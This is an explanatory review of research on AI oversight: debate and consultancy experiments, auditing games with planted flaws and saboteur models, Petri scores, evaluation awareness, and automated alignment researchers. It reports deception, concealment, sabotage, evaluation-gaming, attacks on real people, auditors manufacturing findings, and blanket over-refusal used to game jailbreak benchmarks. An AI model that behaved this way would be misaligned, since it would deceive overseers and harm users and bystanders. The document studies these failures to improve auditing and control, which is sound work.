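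*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with a p-value of 0.028, which meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not a stricter one of 0.005. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

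An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two answers. Some of the AI judges, which the researchers chose because they were weaker than the debaters, did far better without any debate. GPT-5.2 started at 84.9% and rose to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85.3% and fell to 79.0%, although the fall could be chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because these AI judges were assigned no false beliefs. Debate improved people's judgments, but not enough to make them better than an AI working alone.

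These experiments cannot show whether false alarms rose along with the number of errors caught. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so rejecting the right answer was the same mistake as accepting the wrong one.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when your own judgment or the evidence says otherwise. Consultancy tests for it directly, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. A judge who always believed the adviser would score exactly 50%, and Carro and colleagues' judges scored very close to that. The adviser's arguments did not help them tell true from false, but this doesn't prove that they trusted the adviser blindly, since guessing would also give 50%.

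In real use, an AI is usually right, which may make its errors harder to notice. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language, chosen so that the AI's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They answered alone, then questioned the AI and answered again.

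Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI's was 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. When the AI's direct answer was wrong, they still got the question right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. That figure overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of those cases the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. The person caught the AI in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways in only 40 cases, or about one in five of the AI's errors.

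The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to read AI-written arguments for both answers first. These participants were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. But the arguments had no clear overall benefit, and the probabilities these participants gave for their final answers were less accurate.

In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to check. Both groups still became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance did not help overall. The effort of checking an answer may make people feel sure of it, whatever they find.

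### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If an AI is right in a share p of cases, the accuracy of the people it helps is

accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀

where q₁ is their accuracy when the AI is right and q₀ their accuracy when it is wrong. For oversight, q₀ matters most, because it measures how often a person corrects the AI. But when the AI is usually right, q₀ has little effect on the total.

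In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of AI help on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting lies by an AI and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people and used the most common of three answers for each item. In one form of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them in advance. The table gives people's accuracy without help and with each form of it. Some figures are calculated from others that the researchers report.

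| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| When the AI was wrong | 37% → 21% | 36% → 22% |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |

Assisted people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's errors, even though the help appears to make little difference in the third row alone. They scored lower with Sonnet's help than Sonnet did alone, and about one point higher with Gemini's help than Gemini did alone.

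The same behaviour would look like progress on easier questions. Sonnet's help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points when Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 points when Sonnet was wrong, so total accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more than 69% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, total accuracy would rise by five points, but people would still catch barely half as many of its errors as they did without its help.

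When people checked the agents' plans, help reduced both false alarms and catches, whereas OpenAI's critics had increased both. People wrongly flagged fewer safe plans, but they recognised only 81% or 85% of the detailed unsafe ones, depending on the kind of help, compared with 90% unaided. At 81%, they missed 19% of these unsafe plans, nearly double the 10% they missed unaided.

The way Shi and colleagues assigned people to conditions does not support causal claims, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. However, the candidate answers do seem to have misled people. On the dataset about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate chose the right one. That is worse than picking at random, even though the display hid which answer Sonnet preferred.

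More encouragingly, people in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* improved even on questions the AI could not solve. They had tried each problem alone before chatting with the AI. They also improved with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored below the average person. An AI can evidently help people think without supplying the answer, and it may matter that these people had formed their own view first.

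### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the clearest case of a human-AI team beating a strong AI. In the study, people checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

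The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They then gave people only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. On those, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They also tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. When the display included the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people did much better if the AI was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. Only one display helped without making people less accurate when the AI was wrong. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, but no reasoning or verdict. Accuracy with this display rose from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and was 64% instead of 62% when it was wrong. Combining the AI with people who used this display brought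 overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Some of that last gain may come from practice, because many participants had done the task before. In a later round, people had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped them, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them worse. The combination still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%. A developer that chose its checking tool from the earlier results would by then have had an assistant that no longer helped. Overall accuracy combines missed falsehoods and false alarms, so these figures do not show how each changed.

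Choosing between the AI's answers and people's is harder on other tasks. Shi and colleagues calculated that someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided people would score 78%, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, scores averaged 0.3 points lower than those of the AI alone or the people alone, whichever did better.

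### Where teams do better

These mixed results fit the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and its update, *AutoAnalysis*, which both found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone. In the 2024 review, teams did worse than the better partner on tasks that involved making a decision, but better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Teams also did better than either partner when people alone were better than the AI, but worse than the AI when it was the better partner.

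In the review, teams did badly on decisions and on tasks that the AI does better alone. Checking an AI's work is a decision, and increasingly one that the AI makes better alone. The review's average result may be out of date, though. Recchia and colleagues point out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the review and found that teams tended to do better when participants learned whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when participants got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Feedback might help explain why Bowman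 and colleagues' participants did so well, since they saw the answer after each question.

### Running out of known answers

Feedback and scoring in these experiments require questions with known answers, and suitable questions are becoming scarce. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty benchmarks. They wanted answer keys that were at least 90% accurate and questions on which an AI scored below 70%, and they rejected many benchmarks because the AI scored too high.

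Better AI also makes errors in answer keys matter more. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is wrong 3% of the time and an AI is wrong 2% of the time, independently. They will disagree on about 4.9% of questions, and the AI will be right on 60% of those. An experiment that counted each disagreement as an AI error would mostly penalise people for agreeing with correct answers.

Planting errors lets researchers be more certain which errors a checker should find, and auditors use the same method on whole models. But McAleese and colleagues caution that the bugs people insert differ from the ones AI makes, and that the programs they tested were short. Real bugs can be spread across many parts of a large program.

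Sandwiching needs experts who can mark the results, so it can only cover questions that some people can already answer, and better data cannot remove this limit. The most important judgments about advanced AI, such as whether a system far more capable than its overseers has hidden aims, may be beyond every expert. Researchers can look for a trend by widening the gap in ability between judge and AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that did this with four games. Debate worked best for a given gap, but every method failed more often as the AI under supervision grew stronger. A team that catches 80% of errors on questions experts can mark should therefore expect to catch a smaller share on harder questions, and it has no answer key for measuring the drop.

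## Alignment audits tested on models with planted flaws

Someone auditing an AI model for hidden aims usually has no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers can create one by planting a flaw themselves, in a test called an auditing game. One team trains a hidden aim or behaviour into a model and checks that the model shows it. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is then investigate with a fixed set of tools and a limit on time or effort, and report what they think is wrong. The first team compares their report with the truth. If the test also includes some models with no planted flaw, the team can count false alarms as well as detections.

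Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in March 2025 with four teams of human auditors. The model they audited aimed to earn high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, and Anthropic had trained it to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also audited the same model, so their success is weak evidence that auditors would find other flaws.

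### Auditors that can play again

A human auditor can play each game only once, but researchers can run an AI agent on the same game from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents, one of which investigated the model from the March game. That agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity.

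A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and often became fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts can have this effect even if no agent gets better. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, have a 43% chance of including at least one success, although something must then pick out the right answer.

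The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent searched broadly and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Its detection rate does not account for the reviewer's time or the false leads.

Anthropic had also used the March game to develop the investigating agent, so the 42% may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar model.

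### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on a wider range of flaws. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, making 56 models in total. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour, using a stronger method for half of them.

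The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess described that behaviour. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for every target and set of tools.

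| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts to write the user's next message, prepared by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
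| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

The best tool raised success by 22.5 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely between targets. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Tools that examine or change internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training.

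We can learn little about false findings from these success rates. Each model had one planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so most guesses had to be wrong, repeat each other or describe some quirk that Llama already had. Wrong guesses were not penalised, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted flaw, so an auditor that reported a problem in every model would lose no marks.

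### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them in isolation but did not help the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often did not use the tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where they could ask the target to continue raw text, they never tried it. A helper model that wrote varied prompts and ran them automatically solved much of this problem.

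Tools can also distract an agent from methods that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Honesty steering led agents to pursue false leads because the altered models often reported faults they did not have.

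Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target became much more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

A tool's contribution therefore depends on a chain of steps:

chance of success through the tool = P(agent uses it) × P(it reveals evidence, if used) × P(right conclusion, given the evidence)

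A hypothetical tool that reveals good evidence 90% of the time would look excellent when tested alone. But if the agent used it in a third of audits and interpreted the evidence correctly 60% of the time, the tool would lead to the right answer in only 18% of audits. Full audits are expensive, so developers have a practical reason to test only whether a tool reveals good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on 12 of the models while refining their tools, before running the full audits.

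The gap may be smaller for people or for stronger agents. Anthropic cautions that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a human auditor, and vice versa.

### What a falling Petri score means

Petri, which produced those distracting summaries, is also a standard part of real audits. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, it automates work that researchers would otherwise do by hand, from building the test environment to reading the transcripts.

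Each test begins with a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model simulates the situation by writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the target model uses. It can also return to an earlier point and try something different. A judge model then scores the finished transcripts against a fixed set of criteria. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

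A Petri score is an average over simulated situations that somebody chose. A developer might test a model on equal numbers of blackmail and research sabotage scenarios and find that it misbehaves in 10% of the first and 4% of the second, or 7% overall. If retraining eliminates the blackmail but does not change the sabotage, the score falls to 2%, even though a company that uses the model only for research is no safer than before.

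Something similar has happened in practice. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but researchers who used Petri to explore new simulated settings still found models misbehaving. AuditBench offers similar evidence, because Petri's default seeds at the time concentrated on high-stakes sabotage and covered many of the planted behaviours poorly.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, say that Petri scores are useful for comparing models but mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately provocative mix of prompts. A lower score is good evidence that a new model behaves better than the old one in those simulations, as long as the seeds, auditor and judge stay the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic,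 so a fair comparison with an older model required retesting it. The same limits apply when researchers use Petri to check a fix made through training, as Chen and colleagues did.

### What a person added to the AI auditor

To test whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model working against the company, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and left two benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

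He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged it. The evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, because if ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.035. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those marked as bizarre.

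In this game, a person with AI did better than the AI alone, but nobody audited the models without AI help, so the game gives no estimate of uplift. An unaided auditor could not have staged 2,000 conversations in two hours. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so a few dozen well-chosen conversations might have been enough to expose them.

The game also included only five models, so someone guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. The benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone, and Bowman would have had less to add.

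A randomised trial of uplift would have to give auditors with and without the AI agent equal time and the same mix of flawed and clean models, and count false alarms in both groups.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter even more when developers train AI auditors, because an auditor may learn to produce whatever earns a reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor. When they rewarded it for transcripts that looked concerning, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. It learned to state conclusions it had not established when they used a simple pass-or-fail reward on models with planted behaviours.

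Training an auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training cases had no planted flaw. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 99% on a measure of avoiding false positives. False positives did not stay low without the flaw-free cases.

Even a modest rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when real problems are rare. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave AI auditors records of agents' work that people had already labelled. When the strongest auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records, they caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. If 100 of 10,000 records contained sandbagging and the rest were clean, an auditor with these rates would catch 80 of the 100 but also flag 495 clean records,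 so only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable when a developer must catch nearly every case. They also quote METR's warnings about its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it had to delegate much of the reading to AI. It said its analysis agents were often unreliable, might have made errors it had not caught, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

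### Estimating what both audits missed

In a real audit, nobody knows how many flaws the model has. A method that ecologists use to count animals can estimate the number from two independent audits of the same model. If audit A finds 20 flaws, audit B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, together they have found 25 distinct flaws (20 + 15 − 10).

B found 10 of A's 20 flaws, which suggests that B detects about half of all flaws. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

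estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

So there are probably about five flaws that neither audit found. This estimate is rough because a small change in the overlap changes it a lot. If the audits had still made 20 and 15 findings but shared only eight, the estimated total would be about 38.

The calculation assumes that one audit is no more or less likely to find a flaw if the other found it. Usually, though, some flaws are easier for any audit to find. For example, a model might have 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, with each audit having an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one.

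| Average result | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each audit | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |

The formula gives (18 × 18) / 13, or about 25. The auditors would think they had missed two flaws when they had missed 17. Although neither audit copied the other, both mostly found the easy flaws, so their findings overlapped heavily and the search looked nearly complete. Flaws that neither audit can detect don't affect the estimate at all, whether there are five or 500 of them.

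Two audits that use related AI models are especially likely to miss the same flaws, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. But false findings can push the estimate above the true number. In the first example, if four of A's 20 findings were false and B reported none of them, the correct estimate would be 24 instead of 30. Auditors therefore have to confirm their findings before counting them.

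*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring about coverage, which was the problem with the first search, but less so about any kind of incident that Claude tends not to recognise as serious.

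### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A flaw that researchers add in a short burst of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, which would favour interpretability tools in particular. Anthropic also cautions that artificial behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

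If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, detection rates on them overstate how well an auditor would do on natural flaws. Failures are still informative, because an auditor that misses most planted flaws gives us no reason to trust it with natural ones. Planted flaws can also be harder to find, since researchers often train models to conceal them, while some natural flaws are obvious in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's auditing agents found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what its developers called a "spiritual bliss" state, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

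When two groups of auditors face the same planted flaws, the difference between their results may not carry over to natural flaws, just as detection rates may not. In AuditBench, tools that helped agents on one type of model hurt their performance on another. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models best resemble future ones. A tool that helps on all of them is more likely to help with natural flaws, but no number of planted types can guarantee that natural flaws behave similarly.

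### When the model suspects a test

Audits also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. In 96% of runs in pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

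A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines another measure, based on Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, this measure linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

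A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a statement that it was part of a benchmark. The statement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested one environment and calls the results very tentative. If they are correct, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

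In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's security test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

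Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model behaves well in 2,000 independent test runs, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.15% of such situations. But in the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the runs without suspicion are informative. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 80 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 3.7%. Doubling the number of runs would lower the limit to about 1.9%. Keeping 2,000 runs but making them realistic enough that the model suspects a test in only 80% of them would lower it to about 0.75%.

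## Automated alignment researchers compared with human researchers

AI agents can now do much of the work of fixing faults that audits find in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, such as a model abandoning a correct answer because a user objected. The agent guesses which other requests would provoke the same fault and writes examples of each kind, along with similar requests that the model should simply answer. It then retrains the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of training data after each attempt.

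On an outside benchmark, this cut the sycophancy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, from 68% to 42% with hardly any loss of general ability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement on the team's own tests was only just over two percentage points, because the agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary data to stop the model from losing other skills. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent only with simpler recipes for choosing the training data, so their study shows that the agent can fix faults, but not whether it does so better than a human researcher. Two later studies at Anthropic included people.

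### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given automated alignment researchers (AARs) a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to perform much better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI that knows more than they do.

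The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. With a teacher score of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a new method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. The problem is outcome-gradable because the PGR is an objective measure that can score any solution.

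The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

The agents worked about 800 hours in total, while the two researchers worked 112 hours between them, assuming eight-hour days. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including computing. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, the two researchers' time would have cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money. But the two researchers were only tuning published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones.

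The researchers also contributed to the agents' success by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human score.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and were in effect tuning their methods on the test, so results on new tasks are more informative than the 0.97. The team applied the best idea to maths and coding problems, adjusting its settings but not the method. It scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the human baseline. A second idea scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

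Anthropic also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this idea as the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as a technique with a PGR of 0.78. That technique estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels before training. The researchers' account is more specific and probably right. If so, the best idea, with a PGR of 0.97, was not tried in production, and the failure is only weak evidence about it. The trial also leaves open whether any of these ideas helps a production model.

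### Ten faults in small models

The August study by Chen and colleagues moved from one research problem to ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model with between two and seven billion parameters. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted towards their score, but they never saw the test questions. After each attempt they learned how much of the available improvement they had achieved on each benchmark:

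closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). This penalises uneven results. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

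For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The figures in the table come from Chen and colleagues' charts.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best agent method | Gap closed by the best human idea | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% | 0% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 6 |
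| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 15% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – | 0 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 1 |
| Hallucination | 40% | – | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

The agents' methods had to pass a check that the model had kept its general abilities. The scores in the human column don't take that check into account, which slightly favors the human researchers, but the agents still did better on all seven failures.

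### Why the human baseline was weak

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to describe an idea in writing. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each idea, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the experiments. The 28 researchers never saw the results, so they could not use them to improve their ideas.

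The geometric mean made this a serious handicap, because an idea that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but made a third slightly worse would score zero. An agent could see which benchmark had fallen and correct the problem in its next attempt, while a person would never find out. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and some might have needed only a small correction.

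The deception results suggest that feedback may have been important. The best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. They differed mainly in refinements, which are easier to find by trial and error than by thinking in advance.

A team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. At about $4 per agent-hour, the AI model cost less than $130, plus the cost of computing for training. A single human idea could cost $1,200. This low cost is a strong reason for a developer that already has good benchmarks to let agents search for methods.

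Chen and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that agents are better researchers than people. A direct comparison would give people and agents the same feedback and either the same budget or the same number of attempts, then score each side's final choice on a new test. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat their result as such a comparison. The current version of their paper describes the human ideas as "one-shot", and its title no longer says that the agents "reliably" mitigate alignment failures.

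The team also tested whether people could help by giving the agents a starting idea. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. The difference may be that in August all the agents began by reading a survey of the published research, so even the unguided ones started from human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their methods more varied at first, but the variety was gone after about 20 methods.

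### The best of 150

The winning agent method also had the highest score of about 150, so it probably owed part of that score to luck. Suppose that none of the 150 methods had any effect, so their true scores were all zero, and that random error had a standard deviation of 0.05. The best method would still look about 0.13 better than the untrained model:

expected best score = true score + 2.65 × noise = 0 + 2.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

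The multiplier grows with the number of attempts, from 0 for a single attempt to about 1 for four, 2.65 for 150 and 3.2 for 1,000. The best of four human ideas would therefore also look about 0.05 better than it was, which leaves the agents with an unfair advantage of about 0.08. That could explain more than half of their 14-point lead on sycophancy but very little of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks. Noise of 0.05 is plausible for these benchmarks, which averaged about 200 questions each. The bias would be smaller if the methods differed a lot in real quality, because the winner would then more often be a truly good method.

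The geometric mean offers some protection against luck, because with three independent benchmarks, a useless method has a one in eight chance of improving on all of them. But among 150 useless methods, about 19 would still do so.

The hidden benchmarks are a better safeguard, because they played no part in choosing the top-scoring methods. Chen and colleagues found that the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. If the methods were useless, this would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. The hidden test was more demanding for some failures than for others. For prompt injection, the model had to use tools as an agent, but for power seeking, the test only used different games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

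The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. They used Petri for that instead, and models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These safeguards provide good evidence that the agents' methods reduce the faults. However, they do not correct the size of the agents' lead over people, because that lead was measured on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for.

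### What one benchmark would have missed

Some of the most useful results come from runs in which Chen and colleagues removed a safeguard. When agents optimised for only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%).

Three more teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. All three improved their own score, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero. An easy way to raise the score was to make the model refuse more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed, so a team that looked only at the HarmBench score would have chosen the wrong methods. At least one of the methods that failed the check left a model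 answering only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% minimum.

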